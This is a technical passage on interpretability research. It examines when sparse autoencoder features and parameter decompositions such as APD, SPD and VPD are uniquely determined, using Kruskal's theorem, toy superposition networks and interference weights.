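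For inputs of length one with 40 active atoms, the published bound requires an error below 0.7 per cent of the input's length, even in the best case. The TopK SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had a mean squared error of 0.166, which corresponds to about 40 per cent of the length. The theorem therefore explains what could make SAEs agree, but it doesn't guarantee agreement for this one.

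### Agreement between training runs

In practice, SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights agree only in part. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two TopK SAEs one to one. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to those of the same partner. The shared fraction was 42 per cent for SAEs with about 32,000 features on Pythia-160M, and 30 per cent for SAEs with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B. This fraction rose with more training and fell as the number of features increased.

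Song and colleagues report a more encouraging average similarity of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. Because this is an average, many features could still have no good match.

In the largest comparison, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Training for longer reduced the share of unstable features at first, but it levelled off at about 8 per cent.

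Gerasimov and colleagues suspect a rotation ambiguity among the unstable features, and they built an artificial dataset to show how it could arise. The dataset had 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in one plane. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark was at most 3, although each data vector contained 8 features. The 80 general features reappeared in almost every run, while those in the plane did so only about a quarter of the time, so a low spark does not necessarily make the whole dictionary unstable.

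In GPT-2, the unstable features from one run also span much the same subspace as those from another. But that subspace is much larger than a plane, with an effective dimension about 60 per cent that of the whole space, so this is weaker evidence that rotation is the cause. Paulo and Belrose instead attribute the instability to the many local optima of the SAE loss. Each cause could account for some of the unstable features.

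Standard SAEs agreed much better than TopK SAEs in the GPT-2 experiment, with 81 per cent of features stable and 0.3 per cent unstable at a similar sparsity. But they explained less of the variance in the activations, 83 per cent compared with 89 per cent for TopK SAEs. In Song and colleagues' artificial test, the standard SAE was further from the truth, so a more repeatable method is not necessarily more accurate.

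Two SAEs can also have similar dictionaries but use different atoms on the same input. For the TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.81 between paired atoms. Yet of all the atoms that either SAE used on an input, only 40 per cent were used by both. On artificial data with random atoms, a more powerful encoder and two other changes raised this overlap from 11 per cent to 99.7 per cent. On Pythia-160M, the same changes reduced the reconstruction error but left the overlap at 38 per cent. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining problem is mostly optimisation. Another possible cause is that real activations are not sparse combinations of a fixed set of atoms.

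### Ordering the features

In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) train an SAE to reconstruct its input from the first feature, the first two, the first three and so on, which pushes the most useful features to the front. According to their theorem, this recovers the true dictionary, with its features in order of frequency, if the dictionary's spark exceeds 2m. They infer that the dictionary is unique from the spark condition alone, but the proof also needs a condition on the variety of the data.

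In principle, ordering the features removes only the harmless freedom to relabel them. But in an artificial test with 100 atoms in 80 dimensions and 5 active at a time, it also raised the average similarity to the true dictionary from 0.48 for an ordinary SAE to 0.81, and the similarity between runs from 0.57 to 0.66. The reconstruction error fell by more than two thirds. The ordinary SAE had evidently stopped at a poor solution, so the ordering, along with a schedule that froze finished features one by one, seems to have helped training find a better one. The ordinary runs were also more similar to one another than to the true dictionary, so they made some of the same mistakes.

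Wang and colleagues compared ordered SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs, which order groups of features instead of single ones, on real activations from the language model Gemma-2 2B. The ordered SAEs put features in a more consistent order, and their early features agreed better between runs. Over all 4,096 features, however, their features agreed less between runs than those of the Matryoshka SAEs.

### Feature splitting

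When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, several narrower features often replace one broad feature, which is called feature splitting. For example, suppose the activation is p + c at a comma and p + f at a full stop, where p, c and f are perpendicular vectors and c and f have the same length. If the two marks are equally common, the best dictionary with one feature contains a general punctuation feature, p + (c + f)/2. The best dictionary with two features contains a comma feature, p + c, and a full-stop feature, p + f. A dictionary with three features, p, c and f, also reconstructs both activations exactly, with two features active at a time.

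A uniqueness theorem for a fixed number of atoms only compares dictionaries of the same size, so it can't be used to choose between these dictionaries. Two SAEs with 4,000 features could have identical dictionaries, and so could two with 16,000, even if the small and large dictionaries gave different descriptions of the same model. Checking the spark doesn't help either, since the comma and full-stop atoms are not parallel.

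Chen and colleagues handle splitting by changing the definition of identifiability. They allow another dictionary to have more atoms, provided that these can be sorted into groups so that each true feature is approximately a positive combination of the atoms in one group. The smallest dictionary that meets their conditions is then unique. But they also limit how often features can coincide, which excludes the dictionary p, c, f because every comma is also a punctuation mark. The theorem therefore does not cover hierarchies of general and specific features, where splitting is most likely.

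### Parameter components and gradients

Hillar and Sommer's theorem carries over to one simple case, even though we don't observe the sum of the parameter components in use on an input. The case is a single linear layer W where removing the unimportant subcomponents in any combination leaves Wx exactly the same. A subcomponent u vᵀ adds (v·x)u to the output, so each unimportant one must add zero. The output is therefore a sparse combination of the important subcomponents' write directions, and these directions form a dictionary.

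If the outputs are varied enough and the spark is large enough, the outputs determine the write directions and the strength v·x of each one on every input. If the inputs span the whole input space, these strengths determine the read directions. For the earlier layer diag(3, 1), with inputs that are multiples of (1, 0) or (1, 1), the outputs are multiples of (3, 0) or (3, 1), which gives the write directions. The first write direction has strength 1 on (1, 0) and 0 on (1, 1), so its read direction is (1, −1). The second has strengths 0 and 1 on the same inputs, so its read direction is (0, 1). This is the sheared split, which is now the only decomposition with two subcomponents and one in use per input.

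In this case the parts sum to W automatically. If the inputs do not span the input space, the sum constraint determines the parts' total effect on the missing directions, but not how much each part contributes to it.

The argument fails under superposition. If each mechanism is sometimes used alone and adds exactly zero whenever it is not in use, the inputs that use one mechanism each must be linearly independent, so there can't be more mechanisms than input dimensions. With more mechanisms than that, some must add a little noise when they are not in use, and proving uniqueness would require a theorem that allows for this noise.

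The sum constraint also limits feature splitting without preventing it. An SAE can contain both a punctuation feature and a comma feature. But if a component P splits into P₁ + P₂, a decomposition can't include all three at full strength, because they would sum to 2P. It can still replace P with P₁ and P₂, so the constraint doesn't determine the number of components.

The theorems apply more directly to L3D, which looks for sparse directions in gradients, because the gradients are observed. Each gradient is a data vector and each direction is an atom. Requiring the directions to have low rank can only reduce the number of alternative decompositions. The main obstacle is that the theorems assume exact or nearly exact reconstruction, which L3D did not come close to on a language model.

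## When patterns of use fix the components

SPD and VPD split a weight matrix into subcomponents and predict, for every input, how much of each subcomponent must stay. These predictions can supply the third index that Kruskal's theorem needs. None of the papers on APD, SPD or VPD applies the theorem in this way, so the k-rank calculations in this section are a new application of it.

### An array of masked matrices

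Suppose a method has split a matrix W into r subcomponents and predicted their causal importances. If we shrink every subcomponent as far as its importance on an input x allows, we get the masked matrix

W(x) = g₁(x) u₁v₁ᵀ + … + gᵣ(x) uᵣvᵣᵀ.

Stacking the masked matrices for many inputs gives an array with three indices, one each for the row, the column and the input. Each subcomponent contributes a rank-one array built from its write direction, its read direction and its use pattern, which is the list of its importances over all the inputs. Put the write directions side by side in a matrix U, the read directions in V and the use patterns in G. By Kruskal's theorem, the array has only one decomposition into r parts, up to order and scale, if

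k_U + k_V + k_G ≥ 2r + 2.

The patterns of use correspond to the concentrations in the chemists' samples. If the network uses two subcomponents on different inputs, they appear in different proportions in different slices, so we can separate them.

The theorem doesn't determine the scale of each subcomponent, because halving a subcomponent and doubling its importances doesn't change the array. Where the sum constraint is justified, it fixes the scale by adding one more slice, W itself, in which every subcomponent has a weight of exactly 1.

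### Five features in two dimensions

Braun and colleagues tested APD on a tiny network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, and the SPD paper later used the same one. The network compresses five numbers into two and is trained to reconstruct them. For an input x, it computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W has two rows and five columns and b is a list of constants. Each of the five inputs, or features, is zero 95 per cent of the time. Because features are seldom nonzero together, the network can store all five in a plane, and after training the columns w₁, …, w₅ of W point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

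Feature c scales the column w_c of W, so the network needs that column only when feature c is present. Braun and colleagues therefore take the five matrices w_c e_cᵀ as the true mechanisms. Each keeps one column of W and sets the others to zero.

The k-ranks for these five parts are as follows:

- k_U = 2, because any two corners of the pentagon are linearly independent but any three vectors in a plane are dependent.
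- k_V = 5, because the read directions are the five coordinate axes.
- k_G = 5, because each feature sometimes appears alone, so no use pattern is a combination of the other four.

They add up to 12, which exactly meets the bound of 2·5 + 2 = 12 for r = 5, so the decomposition is unique.

We hardly need the theorem for this dataset, because about a fifth of the inputs contain exactly one feature, and on those inputs the masked matrix is a single part. The theorem also covers data in which features only appear in pairs, where each of the ten possible pairs gives a masked matrix that is the sum of two parts. The five use patterns are still linearly independent in that case, so the k-ranks add up to 12 and the parts are unique.

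A larger version of the network stores 40 features in 10 dimensions. Both k_V and k_G are 40, so k_U only has to be at least 2 to meet the bound of 82, which means that no two columns of W can be parallel. A network that stored two features in opposite directions would not meet the bound, because opposite directions count as parallel.

Both methods found the expected parts. Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD 20 subcomponents for the five-feature network. Five came to match the five columns of W, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. To measure the match, they compared each column of W with the corresponding column of every component and kept the highest cosine similarity. The average of these, the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), was 1.000 for both networks. The matching columns were also nearly the right length, averaging 0.99 and 1.01 times the true length. Braun and colleagues had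 reported an MMCS of 0.998 and 0.996 for APD, but its columns were too short, at 0.89 and 0.94 times the true length.

An MMCS of 1 is weaker evidence for APD than for SPD. APD's components can have any rank, so leaving W undivided would also score 1 for both direction and length. The evidence that APD did separate the columns comes from Braun and colleagues' plots. SPD's subcomponents are rank-one, so the columns within each are parallel and it can match only one corner of the pentagon. A perfect score therefore requires at least five subcomponents.

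### A hidden identity matrix

Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an identity matrix I between the two halves of the network, so that the network computed ReLU(WᵀIWx + b), to test whether SPD would split this matrix into five parts, one per feature, as a sparse dictionary method might. They argued that the matrix should count as one mechanism because the network does the same thing to every feature at this step. SPD used two subcomponents for it, the fewest that can add up to a matrix of rank two. In the larger network it used ten. SPD again recovered the columns of W with an MMCS of 1.000. APD failed to find the right parts in these networks.

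Bushnaq and colleagues expected almost all of the identity's subcomponents to be important on every input. If the two in the small network are important on exactly the same inputs, their use patterns are equal and k_G = 1. The k-ranks then add up to 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, one short of the 6 that Kruskal's condition requires. That condition is not necessary for uniqueness in general, but Domanov and De Lathauwer (2013) report in *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of third-order tensors* that it is necessary when there are only two or three parts. They also report that uniqueness with two or more parts requires every k-rank to be at least 2, so more inputs would not make the decomposition unique if the two use patterns stayed equal.

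Every masked matrix is a multiple of I, so any split of I reproduces all of them, just as 2I could be split along the coordinate axes or along (1, 1) and (1, −1). The subcomponents' sum is meaningful, and so is their number, which is the rank of the matrix, but their individual directions depend arbitrarily on the training run.

The larger identity matrix also misses the bound by one, since 10 + 10 + 1 = 21 and ten parts require 22. Any group of r parts that have independent read directions and independent write directions but share a single use pattern also misses it by one, because r + r + 1 is one less than 2r + 2.

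### Blocks of parts

A matrix can contain some parts with their own use patterns and others that the network always uses together. We can group subcomponents with proportional use patterns into one block and add them up. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2018), in *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor*, quote a theorem that the sum of each block is unique if no two blocks have proportional use patterns, all the read directions in the matrix are linearly independent, and all the write directions are too. The rotation ambiguity remains within a block.

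An analyst doesn't need to know the block sizes beforehand. In Jennrich's algorithm, parts with proportional use patterns share an eigenvalue, so a block of rank three appears as an eigenvalue repeated three times.

Another theorem they quote allows more parts than dimensions. It replaces the k-ranks of U and V with the largest number of blocks that are linearly independent however they are chosen. In a 10-by-10 matrix made of rank-two blocks in general position, any five blocks have ten independent read directions and ten independent write directions, the maximum possible. If the blocks' use patterns are linearly independent, the theorem covers up to eight blocks, because 8 + 5 + 5 = 2·8 + 2. These eight blocks contain 16 rank-one pieces, none of which is unique by itself.

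In a decomposition, parts with distinct patterns of use can be determined individually, but parts that the network always uses together can be determined only as a group.

The rule includes the words "can be" because distinct use patterns are sometimes not enough. For instance, we saw earlier that two-by-two slices are too small to identify three parts, even if the parts' weights vary freely.

Parts that share a read or write direction are another exception, because they lower k_V or k_U to 1. Bushnaq and colleagues give an example from ping-pong superposition, a theoretical construction that fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide. The network uses one circuit at a time, and the circuits come in groups of eight that share either their origin neurons or their target neurons. The eight matrices in a group therefore sum to another rank-one matrix. Merging each group into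 one part leaves the total importance unchanged, even though the 64 circuits all have different use patterns, so VPD needs its frequency penalty to favour the 64 separate circuits over the eight merged parts.

The conditions may be easier to meet in the language model decomposed with VPD than in the toy networks. Its 9,972 alive subcomponents average about 415 per decomposed matrix, and each of these matrices has at least 768 rows and columns. In most of them, all the read directions could therefore be linearly independent, and so could all the write directions. The theorem would then require only that no two subcomponents in the same matrix have proportional use patterns.

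Exactly proportional patterns are unlikely in a trained network, but nearly proportional ones also make the parts sensitive to error. Suppose that one subcomponent is active at every position in a text and another at 99 per cent of positions. Only 1 per cent of the masked matrices contain the first without the second, so any error in those matrices goes directly into both parts. VPD finds some subcomponents that are active almost everywhere. One in the second layer's key matrix is always active, and one in the same layer's output matrix was automatically labelled as firing "universally on most tokens". If a matrix contains several such subcomponents, interpreting their sum is safer than interpreting each one separately.

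### Two answers for one matrix

APD and SPD give different results on whether one matrix in a third toy network is a single block. The network receives 100 numbers between −1 and 1, each of which is zero 99 per cent of the time. A fixed random matrix spreads them over 1,000 dimensions. A matrix W_in reads from these dimensions into 50 ReLU neurons, and a matrix W_out writes the neurons' outputs back. The network learns to compute xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for every input, so it must compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. It spreads each function over several neurons and uses each neuron for several functions, which Braun and colleagues call compressed computation.

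The two methods agree on W_in. Each finds one part per input feature, so there are 100 parts in a matrix of rank at most 50. The 100 read directions can be linearly independent because they lie in 1,000 dimensions. If they are, and the 100 use patterns are too, Kruskal's condition requires only that no two write directions be parallel, since 100 + 100 + 2 equals the required 2 × 100 + 2 = 202.

For W_out, Braun and colleagues again found about one part per feature. They trained 130 components because components often stopped responding to any input during training, and each surviving component contained a piece of W_in and a matching piece of W_out. SPD instead split W_out into 50 subcomponents, many of which were important even when only one feature was present. Bushnaq and colleagues treat W_out as one component of rank 50. With one shared use pattern, the k-ranks add up to 50 + 50 + 1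 = 101, one short of the bound, so the subcomponents need not line up with any particular basis, as Bushnaq and colleagues remarked.

Bushnaq and Braun, who worked on both papers, now think the APD result was wrong. They had not been sure in advance which answer to expect. They blame a poor choice of k, the number of components APD keeps on each input. If k is too high, APD uses more components than there are features present and spreads one feature's computation over several. In Braun and colleagues' own tests, removing half of the components usually did little harm if those for the active features stayed, but it did more harm when a removed component also handled part of an active feature's computation. SPD's components overlapped less in this way and more closely matched how the original network used its neurons.

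Counting dimensions also supports SPD's answer. The network applies only a fixed linear map after W_out, so W_out has the same limit as a single linear layer. If it has more mechanisms than input dimensions, some of them must add noise when they are not in use. W_out has only 50 input neurons, so if we split it into 100 mechanisms, at least some of them must add errors to other features' outputs.

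Whether a method allows such errors depends on its settings. When Bushnaq and colleagues put too much weight on the importance penalty, SPD also split W_out into about one part per feature. They regard this as a bad decomposition because the importances fell far below 1 and the output errors grew. Part of the problem was that the training procedure let masks fall slightly below zero. The VPD paper reports that the spurious splitting "largely disappears" after a change that prevents this.

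SPD produced similar results when the neurons were spread over more than one layer. In one network, 50 neurons in two layers computed 100 functions, and in another, 51 neurons in three layers computed 102. For each function, SPD found a subcomponent in every layer's input matrix. The output matrices of all the layers together formed a single block, of rank 50 in the first network and 51 in the second. APD had worked poorly on networks with more than two layers.

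Subcomponents of different matrices can share a use pattern without making the decomposition ambiguous. Mixing a piece of the first layer's W_in with a piece of the second layer's would not give a rank-one piece of either matrix, so no rotation can exchange them. The shared pattern only suggests that they belong to the same parameter component. The rotation ambiguity affects subcomponents of the same matrix, such as the roughly 25 that SPD needs for each layer's W_out in the two-layer network.

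### The choice of use patterns

Chemists measure their array, but nobody can measure W(x). A decomposition method determines the parts and the use patterns together, and these determine the masked matrices. The network's behavior on an input x constrains W(x) very little. For a single linear layer, the only constraint is that W(x)x should equal Wx, which gives two equations for the four entries of a two-by-two matrix.

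In one example, the layer diag(3, 1) receives only multiples of (1, 0) and of (1, 1). On (1, 0), the masked matrix has rows (3, −3) and (0, 0) under the sheared split, and rows (3, 0) and (0, 0) under the split along the coordinate axes. Both give the correct output, (3, 0). On (1, 1), the outputs again agree but the masked matrices again differ, so the two splits produce different arrays.

Both arrays satisfy Kruskal's condition. In each split, the two parts have different read directions, different write directions and different use patterns, so every k-rank is 2 and the sum is 6. Each array therefore has only one decomposition, but the theorem doesn't determine which array to choose. SPD selects the sheared split only because that split has lower total importance.

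APD's version of W_out could pass the same test. If its 100 pieces had rank one, with independent write directions, independent use patterns and no two read directions parallel, their k-ranks would add up to at least 202, just as for W_in. The decomposition would then be unique by the theorem, even though the researchers who proposed it now reject it. The theorem rules out only alternative decompositions that give the same masked matrix on every input.

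The use patterns also depend on the function that predicts the importances. In SPD, the small network that predicts a subcomponent's importance receives only the number v·x that the subcomponent reads. Bushnaq and colleagues call this design "only one of many possibilities". They suspect that telling whether a subcomponent matters sometimes requires information from later layers, in which case SPD would mark some unimportant subcomponents as important. VPD's predictor takes the inputs to all the decomposed matrices at once, so the two methods could assign different use patterns to the same subcomponents.

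Even with a perfect predictor, several sets of use patterns can tie for the lowest loss. The hidden identity matrix I in the five-feature network is an example, because its two parts need not always be active together. For any two corners of the pentagon, w₁ and w₂, I can be split into one part that writes along w₁ and outputs zero when it receives w₂, and another that writes along w₂ and outputs zero when it receives w₁. An input with only feature 1 then needs only the first part, and an input with only feature 2 needs only the second. The other three features need both parts.

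Of the inputs that contain any feature, nine in ten contain exactly one. On those inputs, this split needs 1.6 parts on average and most rotations of it need 2, so an ideal version of SPD's loss would be lower for this split than for those rotations. The two use patterns now differ, k_G rises to 2, and Kruskal's condition holds. But this split uses only one of ten possible pairs of corners. Each pair gives different parts, different use patterns and an array with only one decomposition, and in a perfectly regular pentagon all ten have the same loss. All they share is that their two parts add up to I, so here too only the block is determined.

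## Where the criteria give no answer or the wrong one

Training a decomposition always produces some set of parts, even if the network has no mechanisms that add up to its weights. Uniqueness theorems don't rule this out, because they assume that a decomposition exists and prove only that there is no other. Parts that nobody would call mechanisms can also score best on the criteria.

### Three features in a plane

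Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of the APD paper, doubts that mechanisms generally add up to the weights, an assumption he calls weight linearity. His example is the matrix 5I, which multiplies its input by five, in a network that stores three features in a plane. The feature directions v₁, v₂ and v₃ are unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other. The natural proposal is one part per feature, 5vᵢvᵢᵀ, which multiplies that feature by five, but the three parts sum to 7.5I rather than 5I.

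Lowering the strength from 5 to 10/3 makes the sum correct, and it stays correct if we rotate the three directions together. But each part is then too weak on its own feature. For example, on the input v₁, the first part outputs (10/3)v₁ instead of 5v₁. The other two parts output −(5/3)v₂ and −(5/3)v₃, which add up to the missing (5/3)v₁. Every feature therefore requires all three parts, even though two rank-one parts are enough to build the whole matrix.

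No other three parts would give each feature its own mechanism, because a plane has too few dimensions for three mechanisms that each add nothing when unused.

Heimersheim agrees with APD's answer that 5I is a single component. He credits Lucius Bushnaq, who worked on all three decomposition methods, with an argument from description length. If the plane held 100 million feature directions, listing 100 million parts would take far more bits than listing the four numbers in the matrix. The block rule gives the same answer, because when the network always uses certain parts together, only their sum is determined.

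A part that seems to belong to one feature may be only a piece of such a block. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose only the weights that a network needs for chosen inputs and leave the rest as a remainder. In the five-feature network with a hidden identity matrix, they chose inputs with a single feature and found one rank-one part for the identity matrix, which mapped that feature's direction to itself, but they recovered the whole matrix when they chose three features.

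### Whether mechanisms add up in general

The matrix 5I does the same thing to every feature. The outcome is less clear when a network uses the same neurons for different computations. Heimersheim points out that a ReLU neuron's response to one input depends on its other inputs. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) responds to any positive x₁ when x₂ is 1, but only to an x₁ above 1 when x₂ is 0. Removing one mechanism's weights could therefore disturb another mechanism that uses the same neuron.

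He also describes a weaker requirement. For a network with mechanisms A, B and C, there should be some setting of the weights that runs only A, another that runs only A and B, and so on for every combination. Weight linearity adds that the setting for all three is the sum of the settings for each one. He is unsure whether real networks satisfy it.

Bushnaq replies that the weights do add up in the existing designs for computation in superposition, where a network runs more circuits than it has neurons to dedicate to them. *Circuits in Superposition 2* describes such a design. It packs T small circuits, each d neurons wide, into a network D neurons wide, and spreads each circuit neuron over several network neurons. After the first layer, each of the network's weight matrices is

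W = E₁w₁U₁ + … + E_T w_T U_T,

where w_t is the weight matrix of circuit t, U_t extracts that circuit's activations from the network, and E_t writes the results back. If z circuits are active at once, the design has room for at most about D²/(z²d²) circuits, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a network 1,000 neurons wide and circuits 10 neurons wide, with one active at a time, that is about 10,000 circuits. At this limit the circuits have no more weights in total than the network does. Bushnaq concludes that superposition allows more variables than dimensions, but not more circuits than weights. He has not managed to devise a general scheme in which the weights fail to add up.

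This is only weak evidence about trained networks, because people designed these schemes by hand. When Heimersheim raised his doubt, he knew of no trained network that worked this way. He had thought the toy network for compressed computation was an example, but later concluded it probably wasn't. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) presents a better candidate, a trained network whose solution resembles one of the hand-made designs. The researchers plan to test APD and SPD on it, which would test weight linearity more directly.

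*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) gives a reason to expect that the weights of separate mechanisms often don't sum to the network's weights. Suppose a network must double two features but has only one dimension for both. If it stores one feature as positive numbers and the other as negative numbers, a single weight of 2 doubles both. Each feature on its own would also need a weight of 2, so the shared weight is the maximum of the two, not their sum. The shared weight could be treated as a single component, but Olah and colleagues find this less natural when mechanisms only partly share weights. They describe their note as preliminary and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

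Partial sharing does not always rule out a sum. Suppose mechanism A needs the weights (2, 1), mechanism B needs (1, 2), and the network stores the larger value in each position, (2, 2). A and B add up to (3, 3), so they do not form a decomposition. But it is also true that

(2, 2) = (1, 1) + (1, 0) + (0, 1).

The first two parts make A, and the first and third make B. An additive method could describe this network exactly, but it would produce three mechanisms, one of them shared, where an analyst might have counted two. Two mechanisms with positive weights never need more than one shared part. If many mechanisms overlap in different combinations, the number of shared parts could become very large.

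### Sixty-four circuits in eight matrices

Even when a network has additive mechanisms, the criteria may not favour them. The 64 circuits that can merge into eight rank-one matrices come from a design called ping-pong superposition. *Ping pong computation in superposition* explains the basic idea. Each layer consists of several blocks of neurons, and the input specifies which two blocks to use. A large negative bias silences all but one block in the next layer, so the data move back and forth between the two chosen blocks, with one step of computation on each move. Each pair of blocks has its own weights and therefore its own circuit.

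In the simplest version, with eight blocks of one neuron each, there are 64 pairs. The weights from one layer's blocks to the next layer's form an 8-by-8 matrix with one entry per circuit. Circuits that start from the same neuron share a column, and a matrix with a single nonzero column has rank one. The eight columns therefore form a decomposition with exactly one important part per input. The eight rows and the 64 separate entries do too, so the importance penalty is the same for all three.

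Here the wrong decompositions can satisfy Kruskal's condition, while the correct one does not. If the columns are linearly independent, the k-ranks for the eight column parts add up to 24, above the required 18. The same is true of the rows. For the 64 separate circuits, the k-ranks add up to 66, far below the required 130, because many of the circuits share a read or write direction.

VPD's frequency penalty is meant to separate the circuits. It penalizes each use of a part more heavily if the network uses that part more often, and the network uses each merged part as often as eight circuits combined. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that rank may also be a poor measure of a computation's complexity in other cases not yet identified.

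### One component per input

The frequency penalty alone would favour splitting much further, because it is lowest when each component is important on only one input. The lookup table that Bushnaq and colleagues use to justify their removal requirement has this property. For each training input x, the table contains an invented component that reproduces the network's output on x when used alone. A final component, which is never important, makes the components sum to the network's weights. Someone could invent every component except the final one without looking inside the network.

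A small version for the layer diag(3, 1), with the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), has these components:

P₁ = (3, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ, P₂ = (0, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ, P₃ = (1.8, 0.8)(0.6, 0.8)ᵀ, P₄ = −P₃.

P₄ is the negative of P₃ because P₁ and P₂ already add up to the whole matrix. If the only requirement is that the selected component give the right output, the decomposition in the table uses one component per input. Using just P₁ and P₂ would require both on the third input, so the decomposition in the table appears to be better.

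Requiring that unneeded components be removable in any combination reverses this result. On (1, 0), removing P₄ but keeping P₃ gives (4.08, 0.48) instead of (3, 0). The table would pass the test only if both were marked as important on every input, which raises the average number of important components from 1 to 3.3, compared with 1.3 for P₁ and P₂ alone. In general, a component invented for one input also produces some output on others, and the removal test detects this.

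### Parts that cancel and parts that duplicate

P₃ and P₄ cancel on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues also consider two components that cancel on a particular input, where removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing either alone does not. A test that removes all the unneeded parts together might count both as unimportant, while VPD's requirement makes both important. VPD's answer is better if the two are separate mechanisms, because anyone who edits one will see the effect of the other.

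VPD's requirement is too strict if the two parts are pieces of a single mechanism, since nobody would want to remove them separately. VPD cannot treat this case differently during training because it groups subcomponents into components only afterwards. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know whether this causes much trouble in practice, but they suggest that later methods could do the grouping during training.

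Redundant mechanisms cause the opposite problem, because you can remove either of them but not both. The importance penalty favours marking only one as important, and the criteria may not determine which. The other's weights must still appear in the sum, but if they aren't marked as important on any input, no pattern of use determines how they split into parts.

Vigouroux and Sharkey tested this on a small transformer they trained to copy a number. During training, they randomly switched off one of its two attention layers at a time, so each layer learned to do the copying alone. As they expected, their decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents.

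Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for hidden duplicates in two language models. If a part has a duplicate among the supposedly unneeded weights, removing that part should do less damage in the full network than in a network reduced to the selected parts. They found preliminary signs of missed duplicates in a decomposition of one model's ability to predict CSS, a language for styling web pages, but none in a decomposition of how a larger model completes two common lines of Python. The test works for only a small fraction of subcomponents, so it could easily miss duplicates. They note that decompositions of whole networks have the same problem and that nobody has solved it. Someone who used such a decomposition to delete a fact from a model might therefore leave a working copy behind.

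### How far VPD meets its own requirement

The removal requirement excludes lookup tables, so it matters how well a trained decomposition satisfies it. Bushnaq and colleagues tested their decomposed language model on a batch of 128 texts by searching for the most damaging way to shrink the parts marked as unneeded. They measured the damage by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and altered networks' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical.

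| Steps of search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a network that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the search had made the network far worse than random guessing, even though it could change only supposedly unneeded parts. Random removal did much less damage, raising the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached about 27 per cent of the way through training.

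Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and Shi and colleagues call the requirement "only partially satisfied". But Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because an unlimited search could exploit the noise from idle circuits.

Bushnaq and colleagues also argue from how people would use a decomposition. For example, someone might remove the parts that a model uses for biology. This choice is very unlikely to line up with the noise on some unrelated input, and if it did, the edited model would probably go wrong only on that input. They concede that idle circuits play a small part in computing the output, but think leaving these circuits out is usually worthwhile because the description becomes much shorter and still gives the right predictions in almost every case of interest.

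This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it probably doesn't explain all the damage in the table. The search had to use one set of removals for all 128 texts, so it is more likely to have found a systematic fault than noise on single inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much greater robustness is possible, and propose searching in directions that matter on other inputs in the same batch. They do not know how much robustness is enough for explanations of single inputs to combine into an explanation of the whole model.

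### Weights that belong to no mechanism

The sum constraint assigns every weight to some part, but a trained network might contain weights that serve no purpose. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. An interference weight is a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. A virtual weight measures how strongly one interpretable unit, such as an input token, directly affects another, such as a predicted token. Multiplying the matrices between the two units gives the virtual weight.

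The token "IN" has its largest direct virtual weight to "utions", as if the two formed a word, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Turner and colleagues attribute the connection to superposition, since the model has to fit 4,096 tokens into 256 dimensions.

There are about 331 million virtual weights. Turner and colleagues ranked them by their estimated effect on the output. Removing the 70 per cent with the least effect raised the loss by 0.01, and removing 85 per cent raised it by less than 0.1. They also removed a random sample of virtual weights one at a time. About 48 per cent were helpful on average and 13 per cent had no effect, which leaves roughly 40 per cent that were harmful, though many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The total harm was about a thirteenth of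 the total help.

Many virtual weights therefore belong to no mechanism, but it doesn't follow that many actual weights belong to none. Turner and colleagues point out that no edit to the original parameters corresponds to removing a single virtual weight.

In the five-feature network, the matrix W has ten weights, while WᵀW contains 25 virtual weights between features. Five of these connect each feature to itself, as intended. The other 20 are interference, and exist only because the directions to a pentagon's corners are not perpendicular. If the columns of W have length one, these 20 virtual weights are 0.31 for neighbouring corners and −0.81 for the others. Yet the accepted decomposition assigns all ten actual weights to five mechanisms, one column each, with none left over.

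VPD can also accommodate actual weights that do nothing, by leaving them in the remainder or in subcomponents that are never important. Deleting the remainder from the decomposed language model while keeping all the subcomponents raised the loss only from 2.71 to 2.72, so the remainder contributed little to the model's performance.

Interference could still mislead someone who tries to infer a component's purpose from its connections. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between the components that APD and VPD find. A strong connection between two components may therefore be as meaningless as the one from "IN" to "utions", even if both components are correct.

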